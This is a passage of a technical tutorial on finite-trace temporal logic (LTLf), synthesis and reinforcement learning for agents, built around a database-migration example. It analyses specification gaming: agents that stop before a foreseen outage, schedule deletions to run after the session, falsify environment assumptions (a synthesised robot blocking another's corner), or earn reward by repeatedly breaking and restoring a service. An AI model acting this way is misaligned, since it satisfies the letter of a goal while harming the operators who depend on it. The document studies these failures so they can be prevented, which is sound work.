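An author who writes GF b to make the agent back up regularly has therefore only required a backup at the last step. It is better to bound the gap between backups. For example, G(b ∨ N b ∨ N N b) requires a backup in every three consecutive steps of the run. The outage clause G(o → F r) does not reduce to a condition on the last step, because the condition o separates G from F.

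### Who ends the run

The truth conditions of LTLf take the last step as given. A real agent's run may end because the agent decides to stop, a time limit expires, or a person interrupts it.

In *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights*, Zhu and De Giacomo (2022) let the agent decide when the run ends. The agent has a "stop" action that its policy must eventually take, and the trace ends just before it does. To satisfy the formula, the agent only has to stop when the automaton is in an accepting state. In the orderly migration {}, {b}, {o}, {r, m}, {d}, it could stop after step 4 or step 5.

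Much of the work on synthesis instead lets the agent run forever. An endless run counts as satisfying the formula if at least one of its finite beginnings does, so any harm the agent does after that beginning is ignored. If the migrating agent finishes at step 1 and deletes the old tables without a backup at step 2, the whole run still counts as a success, because the beginning {m} satisfies the migration formula. The convention makes sense only if the agent's activity ends at the satisfying beginning. But Bansal, Li and colleagues (2023) observe in *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* that such an agent never learns that it has reached one.

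Bansal and colleagues also show that agents that do not terminate are harder to check than agents that do. If an agent terminates, a counterexample is a finite run that violates the formula, and searching for one takes memory polynomial in the length of the formula. If an agent does not terminate, a counterexample is an infinite run in which every finite prefix violates the formula. The automaton for these runs can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and the checking problem is EXPSPACE-complete. They therefore recommend that synthesis tools produce terminating agents, although synthesis has the same complexity for both kinds.

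If somebody may interrupt the agent at any step, a guarantee must hold at every point where the run could end. Geatti and colleagues show that, leaving aside the empty trace, F p then requires p at the first step, and GF p and FG p both require p at every step. For the migrating agent, F m would mean finishing the migration in one step, and G(o → F r) would mean restoring the service in the same step as each outage. Only the backup clause is no stricter than before, because it is prefix-closed. So interruptions and time limits, which some people propose as safety measures for AI systems, never cause a satisfied safety property to be violated, but they can do this to any other property.

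### Three hard cases

In each of the following cases, the formula gives a clear verdict that the company would not accept.

**The early stop.** The agent makes a backup at step 1, finishes the migration at step 2 and stops, although it has reason to expect that evening traffic will overload the new database and bring the service down. The trace {b}, {m} satisfies the formula because no outage has happened yet, so there is nothing to restore. Staying would have led to {b}, {m}, {o}, {r}, which also satisfies the formula and is what the company wanted. But if the outage is certain and the agent's attempts to restore the service succeed nine times out of ten, staying satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 and stopping satisfies it with probability 1. An agent that maximises this probability therefore stops before the outage.

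If a clock ends the run after five steps and an outage occurs at the last one, as in the trace {b}, {o}, {r}, {m}, {o}, the formula is false even though the agent had no time to respond. Suppose that every step has a 1 percent chance of an outage that the agent cannot prevent and needs one more step to fix. Then no policy can satisfy the formula with probability above 0.99. A longer run does not help, because an outage can also occur at its last step.

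In the **scheduled deletion**, the agent sets up a job at step 1 that will delete the old tables at midnight. At step 2 it finishes the migration and stops, without having made a backup. The trace is {}, {m}. Since d is never true, ¬d W b is true, and so is the rest of the formula. At midnight the company loses its old tables. Unlike in the early stop, the agent doesn't need to time its stop carefully, because the same run satisfies the formula if it ends at any point before midnight.

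### Repeating the last state, or padding the trace

Planners usually extend a finite run by repeating its last state forever, which is called the infinite-extension semantics. This changes none of the three verdicts on the migration formula, because the formula has no "next" operator, and Bauer and Haslum prove that the infinite-extension and finite readings agree on every such formula. Repeating the last state also assumes that only the plan's own actions change the world, which is false in these cases. Evening traffic is not an action of the agent, and the midnight job runs after the plan has ended.

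Bauer and Haslum mention a stricter alternative, which accepts a plan only if the goal is satisfied whatever happens afterwards. This solves the scheduled deletion problem because the trace {}, {m} has a continuation in which the deletion happens without a backup, so the agent must make a backup before it may stop. Applied to the whole formula, however, the stricter reading rejects every plan because of the outage clause, since any trace could continue with an outage that nobody ever fixes.

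Another way to pad a trace is to add a proposition, "end", that becomes true after the last step and stays true forever, while all the others are false. This suits propositions that mark events, as in the migration example, better than repeating the last state. Repeating {m} would mean that the migration finishes again at every step. De Giacomo and colleagues call a formula *insensitive to infiniteness* if its LTL reading on the trace padded with "end" always agrees with its LTLf reading on the original trace.

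This agreement does not hold for every formula, although researchers had assumed that it did. For example, G a is true of the one-step trace {a} but false of the padded trace, because a is false in the padding. A standard LTL reasoner can test whether the agreement holds for a given formula. All the DECLARE patterns pass except the one with the misplaced strong next, and any formula built from passing formulas with "and", "or" and "not" also passes. The three clauses of the migration formula are all DECLARE patterns that pass, so the whole formula is insensitive to infiniteness and tools built for LTL can handle it correctly. Insensitivity does not resolve any of the hard cases, because the verdicts are by definition the same as before and the padding assumes that nothing happens after the end.

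### Requiring the formula of every prefix

Zhu and De Giacomo use a reading on which a trace satisfies a formula only if every non-empty prefix of it does. Under this reading, LTLf formulas can express every safety property that LTL can, on both finite and infinite traces. They apply it to their description of the environment and keep the ordinary reading for the agent's task. The stricter reading would not suit the task, because applying it to F m would again require the agent to finish at step 1.

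Requiring the formula of every prefix does not help with the early stop or the scheduled deletion, because it adds conditions on earlier moments and none on later ones. For the late outage it points to a rewrite of the outage clause as a safety property:

G(o → (r ∨ N r ∨ N N r))

The service must now be back within two steps of an outage, unless the run ends first. The trace with the late outage satisfies this clause, so the agent is no longer penalised when the clock ends the run before the service is back. But if the agent decides when to stop, it can now take the service down and end the run without violating the clause. With X in place of N, ending the run during an outage would violate the clause, but the agent would again be penalised when the clock ends the run. The choice between N and X therefore depends on whether the agent or the clock ends the run.

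If both the agent and the clock can end it, the trace has to record which of them did. Let t be true at a step where time runs out. The clause

G(o → ((r ∨ t) ∨ X(r ∨ t) ∨ X X(r ∨ t)))

excuses an outage that the clock cuts short, but not one that the agent walks away from. Nor can the agent wait for the clock with the service down, unless fewer than three steps are left. This repairs the late outage without making it easier to abandon the service. An agent that stops before any outage begins still satisfies the clause.

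### Going back to endless traces with LTLf+

Aminof and colleagues propose LTLf+, which describes infinite traces using LTLf formulas about their finite prefixes. A quantifier in front of each formula determines which prefixes must satisfy it. The quantifiers use the same symbols as in HyperLTL, but they range over prefixes of one trace rather than over different traces.

| Prefix | Beginnings that must satisfy φ | Name of the class |
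|---|---|---|
| ∃φ | at least one | guarantee |
| ∀φ | all | safety |
| ∀∃φ | infinitely many | recurrence |
| ∃∀φ | all but finitely many | persistence |

This restores the distinction that finite traces lose. Let φ be F(last ∧ h), which is true of a prefix if the service is healthy at the prefix's final step. Then ∀∃φ means that the service is healthy infinitely often, and ∃∀φ means that it stays healthy from some point on.

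The migration formula becomes

∃(F m) ∧ ∀(¬d W b) ∧ ∀∃(G(o → F r))

The last part requires infinitely many moments without an open outage, which happens exactly when every outage eventually ends. The formula now gives the result the company would want in all three hard cases. The trace continues after the agent stops early, so the formula is false if nobody restores the service in the evening. An outage at step 5 does not violate the formula as long as the service comes back later. The midnight deletion is part of the trace, and without a backup it violates the second clause.

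The drawback of this repair is that nobody ever has an infinite trace to check. A developer can use a finite log to confirm that the migration has finished or to detect a premature deletion, but not to confirm or refute the recurrence clause. To prove anything in advance, the developer needs a model of what happens after the agent's session, including the evening traffic and the job scheduler. A model that ends with the session would again leave out the scheduled deletion.

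LTLf+ has the same expressive power as LTL, so its advantage is computational. Its building blocks translate into DFAs, which are much easier to minimise than automata on infinite traces. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) therefore translates LTL formulas into LTLf+ to use this advantage. The advantage is limited to synthesis, which has the same worst-case complexity as for LTLf. Aminof and colleagues show that checking satisfiability, or checking a given system against a formula, is complete for exponential space in LTLf+, whereas polynomial space is enough for LTL.

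### Describing the state left behind

An author can also keep the finite trace and add propositions about what the agent leaves in place. Let j mean that a deletion job is pending. The clause

F b ∨ F(last ∧ ¬j)

requires that the agent either make a backup during the run or leave no pending deletion at the end. It repairs the scheduled deletion. A simpler option is to change the meaning of d so that it is true when the agent deletes the old tables *or schedules their deletion*. The original clause ¬d W b then forbids the agent to schedule the job before it has made a backup.

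The company could address the early stop by requiring a handover. If w means that a monitoring service is running and will restart the database after a crash, F(last ∧ w) prevents the agent from ending the run with nothing in place to handle the evening's outage. The late outage is harder to address this way because the run ends with the service down. A proposition about that final state can record the outage, but it cannot establish whether the agent had time to respond. The trace needs something like t to show that.

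These additions are easy to make, and they work with every tool that handles LTLf. But whoever writes the specification has to anticipate how an agent's actions can have effects after its run ends. A clause about pending jobs does not cover a database trigger that deletes the tables at the next login, or a message asking another agent to delete them tomorrow. The LTLf+ formula covers both without mentioning either, provided that someone is still recording the trace when the tables are deleted.

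## Policies that satisfy a formula whatever the environment does

A formula specifies which runs are acceptable, but an agent still needs a policy that produces them. *Synthesis* computes such a policy from the formula and a model of the environment. Every run of the policy satisfies the formula, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model, which is the strongest guarantee available for a temporal goal. The guarantee does not depend on probabilities, so an outage that happens once in a million runs matters as much as one that happens daily. A formula is *realizable* if such a policy exists. Many sensible formulas are not realizable.

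### Playing against the environment

De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, divide the propositions into those the agent controls and those it does not. At each step, the agent sets the truth values of its own propositions and the environment sets the rest, which together make up one step of the trace. Treating the environment as an opponent covers all its possible behaviours at once, though it need not be hostile.

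Suppose that the migrating agent controls m, b, d and r, and the environment controls only o. This overstates the agent's control, since the agent can then finish the migration or restore the service whenever it chooses. In a more realistic model, the agent controls only its commands, and the environment controls their effects. Planning for actions with uncertain effects is then a special case of synthesis.

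The algorithm first builds the formula's DFA, which serves as the board for the game. Each pair of choices moves the automaton to its next state, and the agent wins by reaching an accepting state, where it can stop. The algorithm then works backwards from the accepting states. For any set E of states, the *controllable preimage* of E contains the states from which the agent can make sure that the next state is in E:

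PreC(E) = {s : ∃Y ∀X. δ(s, X ∪ Y) ∈ E}

Here Y is a choice by the agent, X is a choice by the environment, and δ gives the automaton's next state. Starting with the accepting states, the algorithm repeatedly adds the preimage of what it has so far:

Win<sub>0</sub> = the accepting states, Win<sub>i+1</sub> = Win<sub>i</sub> ∪ PreC(Win<sub>i</sub>)

Win<sub>i</sub> contains the states from which the agent can force acceptance within i steps. Since the automaton has finitely many states, these sets eventually stop growing. The formula is realizable exactly when the final set, the *winning region*, contains the starting state.

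The sets also provide the policy. In a state added in round i + 1, the agent makes a choice that leads into Win<sub>i</sub> whatever the environment does. Every step brings it at least one round closer to acceptance, so the number of states in the automaton limits the length of the run.

Zhu and De Giacomo also use winning regions to keep options available. In their example, a robot must clean a series of rooms and should remain able to recharge its battery, whether or not it ever does. The policy keeps the robot in a region from which it can still achieve both. As with rollback, LTLf cannot express the requirement that recharging stay possible.

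In the definition of PreC, the agent chooses before it sees the environment's choice. Zhu and De Giacomo let the environment go first, so the agent can react within the same step. The order can determine whether a formula is realizable. For example, an agent that must raise an alarm at exactly the steps with an outage can do so only if it sees whether there is an outage before choosing.

### A worked example

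Replace the outage clause of the migration formula by G(o → X F r), which requires a restoration at some step strictly after each outage. The agent can satisfy the backup clause by never deleting anything, which leaves

F m ∧ G(o → X F r)

The DFA for this formula has four states, depending on whether the migration is finished and whether an outage is open. Only "finished, no open outage" is accepting. An outage at any step leaves the automaton in a state with an open outage, even if the agent restores the service within that step. So if an outage can occur at every step, the environment can keep the automaton out of the accepting state. The preimage of the accepting state is then empty, so the computation ends immediately and no policy can guarantee the formula.

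Now suppose two outages never come in a row. The game must then record whether the last step had an outage, because the environment cannot cause another right after it. This gives six states.

| Migration | Outage | Joins in round |
|---|---|---|
| finished | none open | 0 |
| finished | at the last step | 1 |
| unfinished | at the last step | 1 |
| unfinished (start) | none open | 2 |
| finished | open, but not at the last step | 2 |
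| unfinished | open, but not at the last step | 2 |

The two states added in round 1 are those right after an outage. No outage can occur in the next step, so the agent can restore the service, finish the migration if necessary, and reach the accepting state. From each of the remaining states, the agent can finish the migration and restore the service in one step. If no outage occurs at that step, it reaches the accepting state; otherwise, it reaches a state from round 1.

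The starting state is in the winning region. Under the resulting policy, the agent finishes the migration at step 1. If there was no outage, it stops, and the trace is {m}. Otherwise it restores the service at step 2 and then stops, and the trace is {o, m}, {r}. The order of moves makes no difference here.

With the original clause, G(o → F r), the agent can win even if there is an outage at every step, because a restoration counts for an outage at the same step. The agent can finish the migration, restore the service and stop at step 1, since both {m, r} and {o, m, r} satisfy the formula. But as with the script that backs up and deletes in one step, the formula doesn't fix the order of events within a step. The outage may come after the restoration, in which case the agent stops with the service down. The stricter clause prevents this by not allowing the agent to stop at a step with an outage,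 but an environment with an outage at every step can then keep the agent from winning.

### The cost of synthesis

Solving the game takes time linear in the number of states. Nearly all of the complexity comes from the size of the automaton, which can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. De Giacomo and Vardi prove that synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that an algorithm can solve it in doubly exponential time and that it is as hard as any other problem solvable in that time. LTL synthesis is in the same class, but it requires converting automata on infinite traces into deterministic ones, and no known algorithm does this well in practice.

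Adding propositions also makes synthesis harder, because any combination of true propositions is a possible step. With 40 propositions, there are about a trillion different steps. *Reactive Synthesis using MTBDDs* (Duret-Lutz, Fried and colleagues) stores the transitions as decision diagrams that share their common parts. It also stops building the automaton at accepting states, because nothing after them matters to the game. The paper's solver, ltlfsynt, solves the game while constructing the automaton. It ranked first among LTLf solvers in the 2025 reactive synthesis competition, and *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it outperformed existing tools on the paper's benchmarks.

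*A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) reports that another solver, Cosy, outperformed four leading tools on 3,380 problems. Of these, 3,200 were random formulas, 140 were games such as Nim and 40 were standard patterns, so the result is weak evidence of how Cosy would perform on specifications that a company would write for an agent. Cosy's developers checked its correctness by comparing its answers with those of the other tools, so anyone who relies on a synthesised policy is also relying on the solver's code.

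These solvers are normally built for agents that see all of the environment's propositions. When some are hidden, the policy must work for every hidden history consistent with what the agent has seen. *LTLf and LDLf Synthesis Under Partial Observability* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2016) shows that synthesis remains 2EXPTIME-complete in this case.

### Ending the run before the assumption comes true

The two-step policy depends on the assumption that two outages never occur in a row. Such a dependence is often written as the implication α → φ, where α is the assumption and φ is the goal. A run satisfies the implication if φ is true or α is false, so a policy can also satisfy it by making α false.

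For isolated outages, α can be G(o → N ¬o), with the weak next. The implication then works as intended, because only the environment controls o and a run that ends during an outage does not violate α. If the author instead writes G(o → X ¬o), with the strong next, the agent can finish the migration at step 1 and stop. If there was no outage, the run {m} satisfies the goal. If there was one, the run {o, m} violates α because no step follows the outage. This policy satisfies the implication in every environment but never restores the service.

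Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2018) give a similar example in *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures*. They prove that if the assumption is in a standard fragment of LTL for safety properties, replacing every strong next with a weak next makes the implication realizable exactly when it should be.

This repair does not work for liveness assumptions. The agent needs only one step without an outage, F ¬o, not isolated outages, because it can finish the migration at once, restore the service at every step, and stop at the first step without an outage. But if the author writes F ¬o → φ and evaluates the whole formula on the finite trace, the agent can again win by stopping at step 1, since the trace {o, m} has no step without an outage. Camacho and colleagues describe the same failure in a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean two rooms, but never while the cat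 is in the room. The specification assumes that the cat eventually leaves each room, so the robot can satisfy it by ending the run at the first step, before the cat has left.

They fix this by evaluating the goal on the finite trace and the assumption on the endless trace that would result if time went on. The agent must then achieve its goal and stop on every endless trace that satisfies the assumption. Stopping during an outage no longer helps the migrating agent, because a step without an outage may still come later.

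A realizable LTLf formula always has a policy with a fixed upper limit on the number of steps. Under an assumption such as F ¬o, there may be no such limit, because the agent may have to wait through any number of outages. Zhu points out that this is why even a finite task can need assumptions about infinite traces. Synthesis under these assumptions stays in the same complexity class, but it can bring back the practical difficulties of LTL synthesis.

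An author who has no assumption in mind can also compute one. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) gives a method for finding a weak assumption that would make an unrealizable specification realizable. The method first removes as few of the environment's moves as possible from the game, then adds fairness conditions, which require the environment to keep taking certain moves if it keeps getting the chance. The result is an assumption under which a winning policy exists, but the actual servers may not satisfy it.

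### Preventing the environment from keeping an assumption

Reading the assumption over an endless trace does not help if the agent can make the environment violate it. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win provided no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning the match or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

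Their formal example concerns requests and grants. With q for "request" and g for "grant", the specification is

(GF q ∧ G(q → X(¬q W g))) → G(q → X g)

The specification assumes that requests keep coming and that the environment never repeats a request before a grant. If both assumptions hold, the system must grant each request at the next step. A system that never grants anything still satisfies the specification, because after the first request the environment must either stop making requests, which violates the first assumption, or repeat the request before a grant, which violates the second.

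Real synthesis tools produce such policies. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a maze of six cells, where each must keep visiting two opposite corners and both must pass through the same middle cells. The specification for the first robot assumes that the second keeps visiting its own corners. The tool slugs produced a policy in which the first robot waits for the second to leave, moves into one of the second robot's corners and stays there forever. This makes the assumption false, so the first robot no longer has to visit its own corners.

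One way to prevent an agent from gaining by falsifying an assumption about its environment is to define the assumption as a set of environment strategies. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) treats the specification of a business process as the set of environment strategies that comply with it *whatever the agents do*. The agent must achieve its goal against every strategy in this set, and by definition none of them lets it falsify the assumption. The set must not be empty, so the environment must be able to guarantee the assumption on its own.

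For safety assumptions, Zhu and De Giacomo compute this set by solving a game in which the environment tries to keep the assumption true. They then delete every environment move that the agent could answer by taking the game out of the environment's winning region. The agent has to win the game that remains.

The requirement that the set be non-empty exposes bad assumptions. In the example with requests and grants, no environment strategy can guarantee both assumptions against a system that never grants, so the author has to rewrite them. One way is to make what the environment must do depend on what the agent does. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues (2021), in *Finite-Trace and Generalized-Reactivity Specifications in Temporal Synthesis*, do this for a client that opens a network connection. They assume that if the client keeps sending its opening message, the server keeps responding.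 The server can guarantee this whatever the client does. If the client stops sending, the assumption still holds, but the client doesn't complete its task.

But the requirement also rejects the maze, where the second robot cannot guarantee its visits because the first can always block it. The maze's assumption is still reasonable, since the two robots can easily take turns. Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumption and restrict the agent instead. Their *non-conflicting* policies must satisfy the usual implication and, at every point of every run, leave the environment some way to fulfil its liveness assumptions. In the maze, their algorithm produces a policy in which the first robot waits its turn. The algorithm has the same asymptotic complexity as the standard method. The extra condition depends on comparing possible runs, so no LTL formula could replace it.

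Majumdar and colleagues' method applies to infinite runs and to specifications in GR(1), a fragment of LTL that combines safety properties with conditions of the form "infinitely often". Standard GR(1) synthesis already offers a partial defence, since the system must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. Bloem and colleagues note that this rules out the system that never grants requests. But if the guarantee is only that every request eventually gets a grant, the trick works again, because no finite delay violates that guarantee.

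### When an assumption fails anyway

An assumption can also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air traffic control system synthesised on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the implication is true whatever the system does next, so the synthesised policy might stop serving planes altogether. One of their aims for synthesis is that a system should still do as well as it can in such cases.

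The migrating agent has the same problem. If the whole migration formula stands to the right of the implication, two outages in a row also release the agent from the backup clause, and it may delete the old tables with no backup. The backup clause does not depend on outages, so the author can take it out:

(¬d W b) ∧ (G(o → N ¬o) → (F m ∧ G(o → X F r)))

This formula is still realizable. It requires the agent to protect the data whether or not the assumption holds, but it still doesn't require the agent to restore the service after two consecutive outages.

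### Best-effort policies

If outages can occur at every step and the author makes no assumption about them, a standard solver reports that the stricter formula is unrealizable and returns no policy. Yet some policies are better than others. An agent that finishes the migration, restores the service at every step and stops at the first step without an outage will succeed unless outages keep occurring at every step, whereas an agent that never starts the migration always fails.

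*Best-effort synthesis* compares policies by the environment strategies against which they achieve the goal. One policy *dominates* another if it succeeds against every environment strategy that the other succeeds against. It strictly dominates the other if it also succeeds against some environment strategy where the other fails. A policy is best-effort if no policy strictly dominates it. According to *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023), such a policy always exists, and finding one is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary synthesis. If the goal is realizable, the best-effort policies are exactly the winning ones, so asking for best effort does not weaken the guarantee. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) adds that if the environment's behaviour during a run brings the agent to a point from which it can guarantee the goal, a best-effort policy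 will achieve it from there.

Best effort is a weaker standard than its name suggests, because dominance ignores how likely each environment is. Suppose the agent has one attempt to restore the service and can choose between a method that works 99 times in 100 and one that works once in 100. In some possible environment only the second works, so neither dominates the other, and both are best-effort. The agent needs probabilities to prefer the first. An MDP includes them, but as Bloem and colleagues point out, a policy that is optimal under those probabilities may not win against an adversary, even when a winning policy exists.

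In *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026) split the goal into several objectives and try to satisfy as many as possible, with weights if some matter more. In their example, a robot should visit five rooms. One path always leads to Room 1. On the other path, the environment determines whether the robot reaches Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5. If the aim is to guarantee specific rooms in advance, the robot should take the first path, since the second guarantees no particular room. If the aim is to guarantee as many rooms as possible, whichever they are, it should take the second, which always yields two. A further variant improves the policy during the run whenever events let the robot guarantee more than it could at the start.

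For the stricter migration formula with unrestricted outages, the agent can guarantee in advance only that it will finish the migration and won't delete the tables before a backup. A policy chosen by this standard may ignore outages. Cao and colleagues show that computing the first two kinds of optimum is no harder in the worst case than ordinary synthesis. In their experiments, all three variants solved a large fraction of the benchmark problems.

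### What the guarantee rests on

The proof of the two-step policy for the migrating agent assumes that the agent controls r. In reality the agent controls only a restart command, which may fail. If the environment controls r, the formula is unrealizable even when outages are isolated, because the environment may never restore the service. The author could add an assumption, like the one about the network connection, that restorations keep happening if the agent keeps issuing the command. The agent may then need any number of attempts, so the two-step limit no longer holds.

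The environment model can also leave out events. If it omits the job scheduler, for example, a policy that schedules a deletion for midnight can still be proved to satisfy a formula that forbids deletion.

The assumptions may be wrong even if the agent cannot falsify them. A faulty power supply can cause one outage straight after another. Bloem and colleagues advise being sceptical of assumptions about physical components and human operators. Assumptions about other agents may also be wrong. In the expense process that De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues describe, a traveller marks a trip as customer-facing or internal, and then either an expense handler or a manager decides on the claim. If the handler approves every well-documented claim, a traveller with good documents can guarantee approval by marking the trip as customer-facing, but loses that guarantee if the handler behaves differently.

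Finally, the policy responds to labels, which can be wrong. If the labelling function misses the outage at step 1, the agent receives the trace {m} and stops with the service down. In the expense process, nothing checks the traveller's label, so marking an internal trip as customer-facing also secures approval. Synthesis cannot detect either error, because the solver works only with the propositions and cannot check them against the service or the trip. Synthesis also needs a model of the environment before the agent acts, whereas an agent in an unknown environment has to learn from its own runs.

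## Training an agent to satisfy a formula

If the company cannot write down how its servers behave, it can let the agent practise on a copy of the system and reward it for runs that satisfy the formula. The learning algorithm can work without the transition probabilities of the MDP, as long as it can observe states, try actions and start again when a run ends. But training does not prove that every run will satisfy the formula. At best it gives a statistical guarantee, and for many formulas even that is impossible without further assumptions.

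### Adding the automaton to the state

Rewards in standard reinforcement learning don't depend on the history, but a reward for satisfying the formula does. The usual remedy is to pair each state of the environment with a state of the formula's automaton, which keeps track of the relevant history. The pairs form the states of a *product MDP*, and Olivieri and colleagues note that its rewards no longer depend on the history.

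Suppose the environment is in state s and the automaton in state q. The agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to s′. The labelling function L determines which propositions are true in s′, and the automaton reads them and moves to its next state, δ(q, L(s′)). The probability of reaching a pair (s′, q′) is therefore

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

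An environment with 1,000 states and the migration formula's nine-state automaton give at most 9,000 pairs of states. The training program doesn't need to list these pairs in advance, because it runs the automaton alongside the environment and adds the automaton's current state to what the agent observes.

The agent's reward has to reflect whether the automaton accepts the run. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts, −1 when it rejects and 0 at every other step, and ends the run once it accepts or rejects. This works for automata that never leave an accepting state, but the automaton for the migration formula leaves its accepting state whenever an outage follows the migration. If the program gave a reward of 1 each time the automaton entered an accepting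 state, the agent could collect more reward by repeatedly taking the service down and restoring it. It is safer to give the reward once, at the end of the run, if the automaton is then in an accepting state. The task then becomes a *reachability* problem, in which the only aim is to reach a target. Here the target is that the run has ended and the automaton accepts.

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the expected reward equals the probability of satisfying the formula. The extra −1 for rejection breaks this equality. Suppose one policy satisfies the formula in 60 percent of runs and irreparably violates it in the rest, while another satisfies it in 50 percent and otherwise runs out of time. Their expected rewards are 0.2 and 0.5, so training favours the policy that is less likely to satisfy the formula. The company may prefer this if violations are worse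 than delays, but the formula does not express that preference.

### Reward machines and restraining bolts

A *reward machine* is an automaton that outputs a reward at each step. Adalat and Belardinelli obtain one from an LTLf formula by building its DFA and attaching a fixed reward to the accepting states. A designer can also write a reward machine by hand, such as one that gives a reward of 0.1 for the first backup and 1 for the finished migration. The reward for the backup gives the agent earlier feedback, but the policy with the highest total reward may no longer be the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

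Sometimes the agent already has its own reward, and someone else wants to constrain how it earns that reward. *Automata-Theoretic Techniques for Reasoning and Learning in Linear-Time Temporal Logics* (Favorito, 2022) studies *restraining bolts*, with which an authority imposes an LTLf or LDLf specification on a learning agent. The authority and the agent may represent the world differently. For example, the migrating agent might see only the output of its commands, while the company's bolt reads the backup store directly. The bolt gives the agent the automaton's state and an additional reward, so the agent can learn to wait for a backup it cannot observe itself.

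Favorito shows that under general circumstances the agent can learn its own goals while conforming to the specification "as much as possible". The agent may still violate the specification, because a bolt works through rewards, whereas a shield blocks forbidden actions. If the agent gains 10 in reward for speed by skipping the backup and loses 5 from the bolt, the best policy is to skip the backup.

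### Rewards before the end of the run

A reward that arrives only on success is hard to learn from. An agent that starts by issuing random commands may never finish a migration, so all its runs get the same reward. *Reward shaping* adds intermediate rewards. In its standard form, the designer assigns each automaton state q a potential Φ(q), which is higher for states closer to acceptance. Moving from q to q′ then adds γΦ(q′) − Φ(q) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. The agent is thus rewarded as soon as it makes progress and penalized when it loses progress.

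Over a run of T steps the intermediate potentials cancel out, and the discounted sum of the additions is

γ<sup>T</sup>Φ(q<sub>T</sub>) − Φ(q<sub>0</sub>).

If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every run, this sum is the same for all policies, so shaping does not change which policy is best. If the final potential is not zero, an agent keeps its bonus even if it stops halfway. This is easy to overlook in tasks with finite runs. Favorito discusses automaton-based shaping together with restraining bolts.

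Adalat and Belardinelli instead take the intermediate rewards from their quantitative LTLf, in which propositions and formulas have values between 0 and 1. Negation turns x into 1 − x, "and" takes the minimum of its parts, "eventually" takes the maximum over time and "always" takes the minimum over time. If m is the share of tables moved, F m ("eventually m") has the value 0.4 after 40 of 100 tables. A monitor stores the running minima and maxima in registers and gives the agent the current value as its reward at every step. For formulas that are syntactically safety properties, a violation fixes the reward at zero or a penalty for the rest of the run, so the agent cannot make up for it later.

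In experiments across 12 environments, agents trained with these quantitative monitors did better than agents trained with true-or-false monitors in 11, as measured by a task-completion score that the agents never saw. The gain was largest in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm and the quantitative monitor scored 95 percent against 5 percent. In most of the others, the gain was a few points or less. The true-or-false monitor did better in Frozen Lake, a small grid world, with 62 percent against 59. Handwritten rewards beat the quantitative monitors in nine environments, including a conveyor-belt task designed to test for side effects, where they scored 61 percent against 29. So a graded formula can replace some of the work of designing rewards, but these experiments do not show that it usually replaces all of it.

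A graded reward also changes the objective, because it can rank a policy that never finishes a migration above one that sometimes does. A policy that always moves 60 percent of the tables reaches a final value of 0.6 for F m, while a policy that moves all of them in half its runs and none in the rest averages 0.5.

### Policies that take the formula as input

The methods described so far train a policy for one formula, so training starts again if the company changes the task. Other methods train a single policy on many formulas and give it the current formula as an input, in the hope that it will also satisfy formulas it was not trained on.

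Jackermeier and Abate's DeepLTL is a well-known example. It finds the paths through the automaton that lead to acceptance and turns each into a sequence of subgoals, such as "make a backup without deleting anything, then finish the migration". A neural network encodes the sequence as a vector, and the policy chooses actions based on this vector and the agent's observations. Guo and colleagues compared DeepLTL with four other methods. The table gives success rates for a robot that has to visit some coloured zones and avoid others. "Familiar" formulas come from the same distribution as those used in training.

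| Method | What guides the policy | Familiar formulas | New formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | the formula, progressed at each step | 58% | 4% |
| GCRL-LTL | subgoals found by a heuristic search | 85% | 63% |
| RAD-embeddings | a pre-trained encoding of the automaton | 92% | 69% |
| DeepLTL | an encoded sequence of subgoals | 84% | 71% |
| GenZ-LTL | only the current subgoal | 98% | 96% |

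On new formulas, DeepLTL failed in 29 percent of runs, violating a safety requirement in 13 percent and running out of time in 16 percent. The performance of GenZ-LTL, which the benchmark's developers created, barely dropped, probably because a single subgoal resembles those in training even when it comes from a long and unusual formula.

An agent that works on one subgoal at a time can take a longer route than necessary. For example, a robot that goes to the nearest blue zone may end up far from the green zone it has to visit next. Yalcinkaya and colleagues therefore consider such methods inherently suboptimal and give the policy the whole automaton. They are right in principle, but GenZ-LTL, which works on one subgoal at a time, also needed the fewest steps in its successful runs on the zone task. Errors in handling unfamiliar formulas seem to hurt current policies more than failing to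 look ahead.

### How discounting changes the best policy

With a discount factor γ and a reward of 1 for success, a run that first reaches the target at step k is worth γ<sup>k</sup>, so earlier success is worth more. An LTLf formula such as F m is satisfied whether the run reaches the target early or late.

Suppose a hasty policy finishes the migration in 10 steps but succeeds only 90 percent of the time, while a careful one takes 100 steps and always succeeds. With γ = 0.99, the hasty policy has a value of 0.9 × 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.81, and the careful one has a value of 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37. Training will produce the hasty policy despite its lower satisfaction probability. With γ = 0.999, the values are about 0.89 and 0.90, so the careful policy has a slightly higher value.

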